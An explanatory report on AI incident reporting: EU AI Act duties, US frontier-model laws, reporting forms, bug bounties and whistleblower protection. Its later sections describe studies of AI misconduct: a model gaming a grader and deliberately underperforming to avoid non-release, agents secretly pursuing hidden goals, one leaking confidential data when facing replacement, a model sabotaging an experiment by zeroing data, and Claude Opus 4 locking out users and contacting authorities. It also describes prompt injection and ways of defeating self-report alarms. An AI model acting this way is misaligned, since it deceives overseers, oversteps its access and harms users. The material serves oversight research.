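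Regulators' files could fill some of the gap. The Machine Record, a private registry, already includes crash reports and recall notices alongside press coverage. That helps only where a regulator collects and publishes reports.

Databases also need to classify events consistently. Device regulators share a list of codes with 27 main categories of problem, but AI incident databases have no common list. When two members of Ren's team independently applied the regulators' codes to safety notices, their agreement scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

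The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a common format with 29 criteria, including what happened, the type and severity of the harm, and the AI system involved. Countries can adapt the format to their own laws, and the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists it as non-binding. The format is meant to help policymakers compare incidents and identify high-risk systems. Engineers need the more technical details that developers described to Longpre and colleagues. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found broad support for incident reporting among researchers, but also found proposals with conflicting goals and designs.

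Neither the database nor the monitor guarantees that the developer hears about an entry. A large company presumably sees press coverage of its own products, but the company whose model runs the clinic's booking assistant might not recognise its model in a story that named only the clinic. Richards and colleagues found that public replies are rare.

NHTSA's Order deals with this problem by counting a media report as notice. Once a robotaxi company learns of a news story alleging a serious crash, it has five days to report to the regulator, even if it doubts the story. A story about the booking assistant would not start any deadline under the Order, no matter how many databases recorded it.

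## Laws that require reports, 2024 to mid-2026

The EU's AI Act could require a report about the clinic's booking assistant, but probably not before December 2027. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Most of its reporting duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

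### From a log to a report

Five articles of the Act connect what a system records with what a regulator learns.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 26 | Operator | Monitor the system, and tell the developer and the authorities about risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
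| 20 | Developer | Correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules, and tell others in the chain |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents to a national authority |

Developers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a patient complains after seven months, the firm may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

Article 26 can require an alert before anyone is hurt. If an operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. Because Article 72 does not depend on complaints, it could catch faults that no single case reveals, like those of the overconfident diagnostic device that Babic and colleagues imagined.

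Article 20 requires the developer to tell its distributors, operators, importers and authorised representative about a correction, but does not require it to tell the company that supplied the underlying language model. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer and its suppliers, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaking that rule. The agreement is meant to give the developer what it needs from the supplier, and need not require the developer to send complaints back to the supplier.

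### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes thresholds for these terms. Any condition that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm to health. Damage to property counts if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Act does not require a breach of rights to be "serious", but the draft would limit reports to breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment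 system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.

The draft treats an AI system as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect. In one example, which is close to the clinic's case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

Chockler and Halpern showed that this test can fail when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose the man with chest pain also consulted an AI symptom checker, which told him to wait, and either piece of advice alone would have kept him at home. Removing only the booking assistant or only the symptom checker would not have prevented the harm, so both developers could conclude that they had nothing to report.

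The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected errors by the system's users. If the receptionist was supposed to check the bookings and missed this one, the software firm might blame her and, before any authority had looked at the case, decide not to report it.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

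### When the clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text, including the 2026 changes. The developer must report an incident immediately after establishing that the system caused it or that this is reasonably likely. The developer must also meet a final deadline, counted from the day it becomes aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating the cause.

| Serious incident | When to report immediately | Final limit after becoming aware |
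|---|---|---|
| Most kinds | A causal link is established or reasonably likely | 15 days |
| Someone dies | A causal link is established or suspected | 10 days |
| Critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted, or the incident is a "widespread infringement" | At once | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the draft guidance, it must also be a serious incident.

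The two-day limit may apply less often than it appears to. Operators of power grids, water systems and similar services already report disruptions under other EU laws, some of them within 24 hours. The draft therefore limits Article 73 reports about AI that manages such infrastructure to breaches of fundamental rights, such as a system cutting electricity to poorer areas first. But the draft also has a long passage on when a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible enough to be a serious incident, and a final version would need to clarify how the two passages fit together.

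A developer that needs more time can send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission whether or not it has acted.

### Which duties apply now

The omnibus postponed the three sections of the Act that contain Articles 12, 20 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities to oversee the Act, so in some countries it may have been unclear who would receive a report.

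Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and this formally covers both articles. But the articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed. A transitional clause also exempts systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

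Together, these provisions suggest that developers of high-risk systems do not yet have to report serious incidents. None of them states this outright, and a cautious firm might report anyway.

The transitional clause could put off reporting for much longer than the delay does. If the software firm launches its assistant in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, its duty to report may never begin. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change, but rewording the prompt might not. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

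### The clinic's report under the Act

Suppose the clinic is in an EU country and the software firm launched the assistant in January 2028. Later that year, the man with chest pain is admitted to hospital with a heart attack.

Whether anyone must report this under Article 73 depends first on what kind of product the assistant is, and the Act's categories rely heavily on the purpose the developer states. Annex III covers AI for emergency patient triage, and the assistant does in effect decide who is urgent, but the software firm may have sold it as a tool for filling appointment slots. If it is only a booking tool, Article 73 does not apply. If it is a medical device, the firm reports harm to patients under medical device law, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Such a breach might occur if the assistant regularly gave routine slots to callers with foreign accents because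 it misunderstood them.

Suppose the software counts as emergency triage and is not a medical device, and the clinic learns of the heart attack on 1 March. Under the draft guidance, the clinic has 24 hours to tell the software firm and must then tell the authorities too. If the firm hears on 2 March, it has until 17 March to report.

If the patient dies on 14 March, the 10-day limit for reporting a death applies, counted from when the firm became aware of the serious incident. Under a literal reading, the deadline was 12 March, two days before he died. The firm could avoid this problem by sending an incomplete report early, which is probably the safest course in any case.

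The report could be lost at several points:

- The clinic may never hear about the heart attack. The hospital doctor who treats the man is not the assistant's operator and has no duty under the Act to tell anyone about it.
- The software firm's help desk may not reply. Under the draft, the clinic takes over the firm's duties after 24 hours without an answer, which could leave a small clinic investigating software it cannot inspect.
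- The model company may hear nothing, because the operator reports to the developer and the developer reports to the authority.

These laws could also produce duplicate reports. The authority may hear about the same heart attack from both the clinic and the firm, and if the call recording leaked, data protection law could require another report. Developers of AI in lifts and toys may have to report one incident under both the AI Act and the law covering the product. The Commission promised to explain later how these duties fit together. Duplicates are a nuisance, but they can also be useful. One example is a second account of a crash, which NHTSA now receives less often.

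The correct recipient depends on whether the same company built the model and the assistant. The clinic's assistant runs on another company's model, so the software firm reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If the model company had built the assistant too, under the omnibus the report would go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office would then pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. A heart attack in Portugal could be reported in Brussels and passed on to Dublin. The clinic may not know whose model it is using, so it could easily write to the wrong authority.

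The Act would also complicate the quick repair that the software firm is likely to attempt. A developer investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates and changes to the configuration or the logs. Adding a line to the prompt about chest pain would probably qualify. The firm can still change the prompt to protect the next caller once it has told the authority, and it would be wise to keep a copy of the old one.

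### Reports about general-purpose models

The Act places additional duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies can follow this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act.

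| Serious incident involving the model | First report due |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 has no fixed schedule for later reports, so the voluntary code is stricter on this point.

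The Commission has also published a form for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the form makes clear that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers, though an authority or a claimant could still ask about the facts in the report.

In the clinic's case, the model company would have to connect a heart attack with its model before any deadline began. The code asks companies to look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for firms that use their models to report problems. This partly fills the gap left by Article 20. But a story that named only the clinic would still help little, and any report from the software firm would be voluntary.

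### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws about "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the EU's figure.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

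- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

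A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, and the law protects staff who raise certain safety concerns. A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Such a report is quick to file but gives an engineer little to investigate. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The state may share them with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

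New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. Developers report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the duty begins in January 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful. The shorter deadline could be one of the more important differences when an incident is still unfolding.

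The governor of Illinois signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects all three laws cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two, but also requires independent audits and adds to the rules on internal whistleblowing. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. An audit could reveal whether a company has a working process for recognising incidents, which a regulator cannot learn from the reports it receives.

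### Near misses and models that stay inside a company

The rules differ on which of the four events in the table must be reported. The Article 73 column shows what would apply if that article were fully in force.

| Event | Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receptionist spots the bad booking and the patient recovers | No report | No report | No report |
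| A patient dies after the assistant gives him a routine slot | Yes, if the assistant is high-risk and not a medical device | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and its developer learns of its part | No report |
| An AI agent breaks into another firm's database, and nobody is hurt | Only if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious | Yes, if the breach is serious | Probably no report |
| A model used only by its developer deceives the software monitoring it | No report | Unclear | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

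The receptionist's near miss could still lead to an alert in the EU, because Article 26 covers risks as well as harm, but only if the clinic concluded from one corrected booking that the assistant was dangerous. Infrastructure laws set a lower threshold for reporting. According to the draft guidance, operators of essential services must report incidents that could have significantly disrupted a service, even if they did not.

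California's law is better suited to models used only inside the company that developed them. Its fourth category of reportable incident requires no injury, and large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a developer that discovers deception in such a test has no duty to report it, although another company with a similar model might benefit from knowing.

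The AI Act mostly regulates systems and models that a company has put on the market or into service. It also excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that uses an unreleased model to write its own software may therefore be outside the reporting rules, or be able to argue that it is. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act covered the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not cover future incidents.

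### How much should companies have to report?

Companies want narrow and precise thresholds partly because the deadlines are short. A developer with two days to report has little time to decide whether a disruption is "irreversible". DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the EU's definition are vague or undefined. A company that is unsure may report everything to protect itself, which makes the important cases harder to find. The Commission accepts part of this argument. In its draft, it defends the word "serious" as a filter against reports that authorities would not need to act on.

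American medical device reporting gives that worry some support, since the FDA did not systematically follow up the large number of reports it received in the early 1990s.

Companies also object to rules that cover too many models. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of a frontier model would burden relatively benign models. OpenAI supports the three states' approach, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as focused on the most severe harms. That focus makes the laws cheaper to follow but excludes almost all the harms an ordinary user is likely to experience.

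The argument for wider reporting thresholds starts from the purpose of the laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers need not choose between acting too early and acting too late. If the laws usually require a report only after an injury or a catastrophe, lawmakers may have very little evidence until one happens. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Reports of near misses would add to that evidence with less harm to people, as they do in aviation.

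Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different kinds of report. Urgent deadlines need narrow thresholds, since someone at the authority has to drop other work when a report arrives. Reports of minor events can wait and be sent in batches. NHTSA's crash rules already work this way, and reports of Avride's crashes, most of them harmless, together led to a recall. If thirty receptionists each corrected a dangerous booking, a European authority would learn of the problem only if a clinic or the software firm had already recognised the pattern.

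## Reports from outside researchers, staff and the models themselves, 2025 to 2026

Most AI reporting laws apply only after serious harm, so reports of flaws and near misses are largely voluntary. Many come from outside researchers, and others come from a company's own staff. Developers have also begun training models to report their own misconduct.

### One report for every affected company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed a standard report for flaws in AI models, a way to reach every developer whose model shares the flaw, and a safe harbour, which is a promise or rule that protects people who report in good faith from penalties or lawsuits. FLARE-AI, a free online form that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, implements much of this proposal but cannot offer the safe harbour.

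The form was created because existing channels are hard to find, differ in the information they request and leave reporters to contact every affected company themselves. Anthropic, for example, asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services report it to each organisation separately. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept anonymous reports. Only two ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients said they need to know this to decide which reports are urgent.

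FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing evidence of such material may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers about harm and malice determine whether the report is for an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and the form shows only the relevant fields. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

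The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The person can download it or choose recipients from a suggested list of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI sends the report to everyone the person selects and does not store it centrally.

Suppose the clinic's receptionist spots the bad booking and rings the man back in time. No law in the previous section's table would require a report of this near miss, but FLARE-AI accepts it. She might fill in the main fields like this:

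| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | No |
| Could someone exploit this with bad intent? | No |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| System | The software firm's booking assistant, model unknown |
| Date and time | 1 March, 9.10 a.m. |
| What happened | A caller said he had had chest pain since the morning, and the assistant booked him in for the following week |
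| What should have happened | The assistant should have put him through to reception |
| Possible harm | Physical harm to patients who get treatment too late |
| Severity for one person | High |
| Severity for society | Unknown, since other clinics may use the same assistant |
| How to reproduce it | Unknown |
| Already public? | No |

She can complete most of this in a few minutes, and her answers make it a hazard report. But FLARE-AI identifies the developer from the model the reporter names, and she doesn't know which model the assistant uses. The software firm may also be too small to appear on the list. Her report could reach an incident database without reaching either company that could fix the assistant. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of how to handle flaws that spread through a supply chain to future work.

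If she told the software firm instead, the firm could fill in the form, name the model and send the report to the model company. Article 20 of the AI Act does not require the firm to do this, so an easier way to do it voluntarily would be useful.

Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them used the form to report real flaws they had already found. The team then made several changes, including adding an "unknown" option for the model and changing "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original wording seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

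These tests show that experts can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues say they have yet to study whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and the list of participants does not include ordinary users such as the receptionist.

### Which companies accept reports of safety flaws

Many developers run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security holes. A model that gives dangerous medical advice has a flaw, but usually not a security hole.

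OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), it covers risks including harmful actions by AI agents and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes someone else's agent do something harmful or leak information. A prompt injection attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

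A report that a model underrates the seriousness of chest pain might meet the first of those conditions but not the second, because the remedy could be retraining. OpenAI also has a form for ordinary users to report content.

On the page listing its voluntary commitments, Anthropic invites people to report safety issues and jailbreaks to a dedicated email address. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for reporting jailbreaks that consistently get information about biological threats. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, though the company encourages researchers to report them.

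Some of the paid programs also restrict what researchers can say. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, as does OpenAI's program that pays for biology-related jailbreaks. Secrecy is reasonable for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. But it makes it harder for researchers to put pressure on a company by threatening to publish, and it could prevent them from warning other developers whose models share the flaw, unless the agreement allows that.

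### Safe harbour for researchers

To test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it the questions a criminal would ask, and the developer might respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposed that developers promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher followed established practice for disclosing flaws. The technical one would stop the developer from closing the researcher's account.

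The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith. The proposal named Meta and Anthropic as companies that had kept that power. Anthropic's policy, last updated in February 2025, still promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", act in good faith, although it generally presumes good faith if they follow its rules.

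That policy also excludes adversarial testing of models from the vulnerabilities it covers, so a researcher who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak may have no promise of protection under it.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else sues over the authorised research. CyberScoop reports that the framework extends to AI safety research and builds partly on a US Justice Department policy from about four years earlier. Under that policy, prosecutors stopped seeking charges against good-faith security researchers for violating the main computer-crime law.

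The HackerOne promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the clinic's software firm adopted it, a researcher could test the booking assistant without fear of being sued by the firm. But the firm could not make that promise for the model company, which would receive the researcher's prompts and might object to them.

### What protects employees

Employees can see problems that outsiders can't, especially in unreleased models, but they can lose their jobs for reporting those problems.

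California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. It covers their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thinks a model underestimates the seriousness of chest pain would have trouble meeting that test, because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk.

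SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the reporter each month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's test cars reached executives without such follow-up. Monthly updates would probably have come too late to prevent the crash in Tempe, but they make it harder for a company to forget a report.

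In the EU, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to a public authority. The directive protects those who go to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

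The EU rules protect more kinds of worker than SB 53, and the reported danger doesn't have to be catastrophic. But the report has to concern a breach of law, and most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Until then, an employee who reports that a hospital's triage software is dangerous may have to rely on another law, such as the rules for medical devices.

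### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the breach further.

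Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

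The researchers sent the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They posted it publicly the day before the company responded, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). They feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies prohibited. A company needs to control some information, including details that could help an attacker. Someone could also break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

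The dispute also exposes a gap in SB 53. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among its recipients, so an employee who told one about a danger would not clearly be protected, even if the company had invited the evaluator in. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, staff who aren't sure which conversations are safe may say less to evaluators.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, it receives a further instruction to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

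During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated in its answer therefore keeps the reward for cheating and can earn another by admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might work even if the scoring model is easy to fool. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it but a 50% chance of passing with a fake solution, so training will reward cheating. A false confession might also fool the scorer half the time, but an honest one is easy to write and to check, so it should succeed more often, and training then favours honesty in the confession.

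OpenAI tested this by asking a model for sentences of specified lengths and using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by putting the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

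The announcement gives no average rate of false confessions. In a follow-up with an improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that when the model had not misbehaved, it usually said so in its confession or did not mention the misconduct in question. This was already true before the training, which mainly improved confessions when the model had misbehaved.

Results on one test got worse after training. The test checked whether the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would stop its developer from releasing it. The trained model often admitted that its answers were wrong but did not give the reason. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. The reason would still matter a great deal to an investigator, because wrong answers alone look like ordinary mistakes.

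Confessions also cover only the questions someone thought to ask. The model's written reasoning, when there is any, can reveal problems nobody anticipated, so Barak and colleagues suggest using both. In several of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though some of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than misconduct.

The method is weakest when a model does not recognise its mistake. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. If the clinic's booking assistant rated chest pain as routine because its model misjudged the symptom, a confession would probably report that the assistant had followed its instructions correctly.

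### Reporting misconduct while it happens

A confession comes after the answer, which may be too late if an AI agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report their own misbehaviour as it happens by calling a tool named "report_scheming". Korbak is one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

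Lee and colleagues created 45 artificial workplaces in which an agent was told to complete a user's task while secretly pursuing another goal. They inserted a call to the reporting tool beside each action that served the secret goal, then trained models on about 400 pairs of examples. They aimed to make reporting a habit that accompanies misconduct, rather than to change the model's goals.

They then tested the agents in 15 new settings. In some, the agent had a secret instruction to hide a weakness in computer code or to favour expensive flights. The table shows how often the agent succeeded undetected.

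| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents almost never raised the alarm during honest work. Lee and colleagues set a separate monitoring model to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, and it still missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported themselves. Self-reporting did better when each action looked normal on its own, as with the expensive flights, while the monitor did as well or better when single actions were plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware.

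In most of these tests, the agent had instructions to misbehave, but the most worrying cases would arise without them. Lee and colleagues also put agents in a simulated company where an executive wanted to replace them, without telling them to do anything wrong. Some still misbehaved, and the training made them more likely to report doing so. One agent sent confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool.

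Someone who knows about the alarm can weaken it. Lee and colleagues used another model to search for instructions that would defeat it, and found that describing the secret task as routine compliance work reduced reporting. Combining self-reports with a separate monitor gave the best protection, because the tricks that defeated one tended not to defeat the other. The tests used models well behind today's best.

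Another approach is to question the model afterwards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to admit factual errors and found that the models then also admitted hidden objectives when asked. Questioning the trained models detected these objectives almost perfectly, while untrained models lied. In a later experiment, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that this training also led models to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training.

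Direct questions can sometimes get a model to disclose misbehaviour without special training. In tests described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment by replacing some of its data with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly. Several other models interfered with experiments without permission but disclosed it.

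### Models that contact the authorities

A model could also report the people who use it. Anthropic described such behaviour in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the document setting out its tests of the model. When testers gave the model access to email and other tools, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to the police and the press. In one test, it emailed regulators about apparent fraud in a drug trial. The evidence was fictional, and Anthropic said the behaviour required unusual instructions and broad access to tools.

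Critics objected that customers could not trust a product that might report them. One argument for allowing such reports is that the person who would normally receive an agent's warning may be the wrongdoer. If an agent working on Horizon's accounts had reported bugs only to the Post Office, its warnings would have gone to the organisation that was prosecuting subpostmasters.

The argument against is that a model often has only part of the evidence and few ways to check it. A few misleading files could make an innocent company look guilty, and someone might plant them for that purpose. A human employee who suspects fraud can ask colleagues, consult a lawyer and wait. Because so many people use these models, even a low error rate could produce many false accusations.

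In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepted parts of both arguments. It said that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle once other options had run out. But it did not think Claude's judgement was good enough yet, and it noted that society had no established way of handling such reports. It therefore said that Claude should, for now, treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out.

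An agent can still take less drastic steps, such as refusing to continue, telling its user why, or using a reporting channel that its operator has provided. A reporting channel would help in the clinic's case if the software firm set up the assistant to alert a person whenever it was unsure how urgent a call was.

### Who sorts the reports

AI has made reports much easier to write, but someone still has to read them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-generated security reports that they ended their bug bounty at the start of 2026. According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped a little.

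After the bounty ended, the reports improved. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April junk was no longer a problem, although reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Removing the payments may have discouraged people from sending junk. But curl had also moved its reporting back to HackerOne in March, and AI tools were getting better at finding real bugs, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

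By early October, in contrast, Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, so anyone with a genuine flaw to report there had to find another channel or wait. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says that Google had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some of them describing bugs that did not exist.

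These reports were about ordinary software, where a reviewer can often confirm a bug by running the code. Checking a reported flaw in a language model can take longer, because the model may give a different answer each time and one correct answer doesn't prove the report false.

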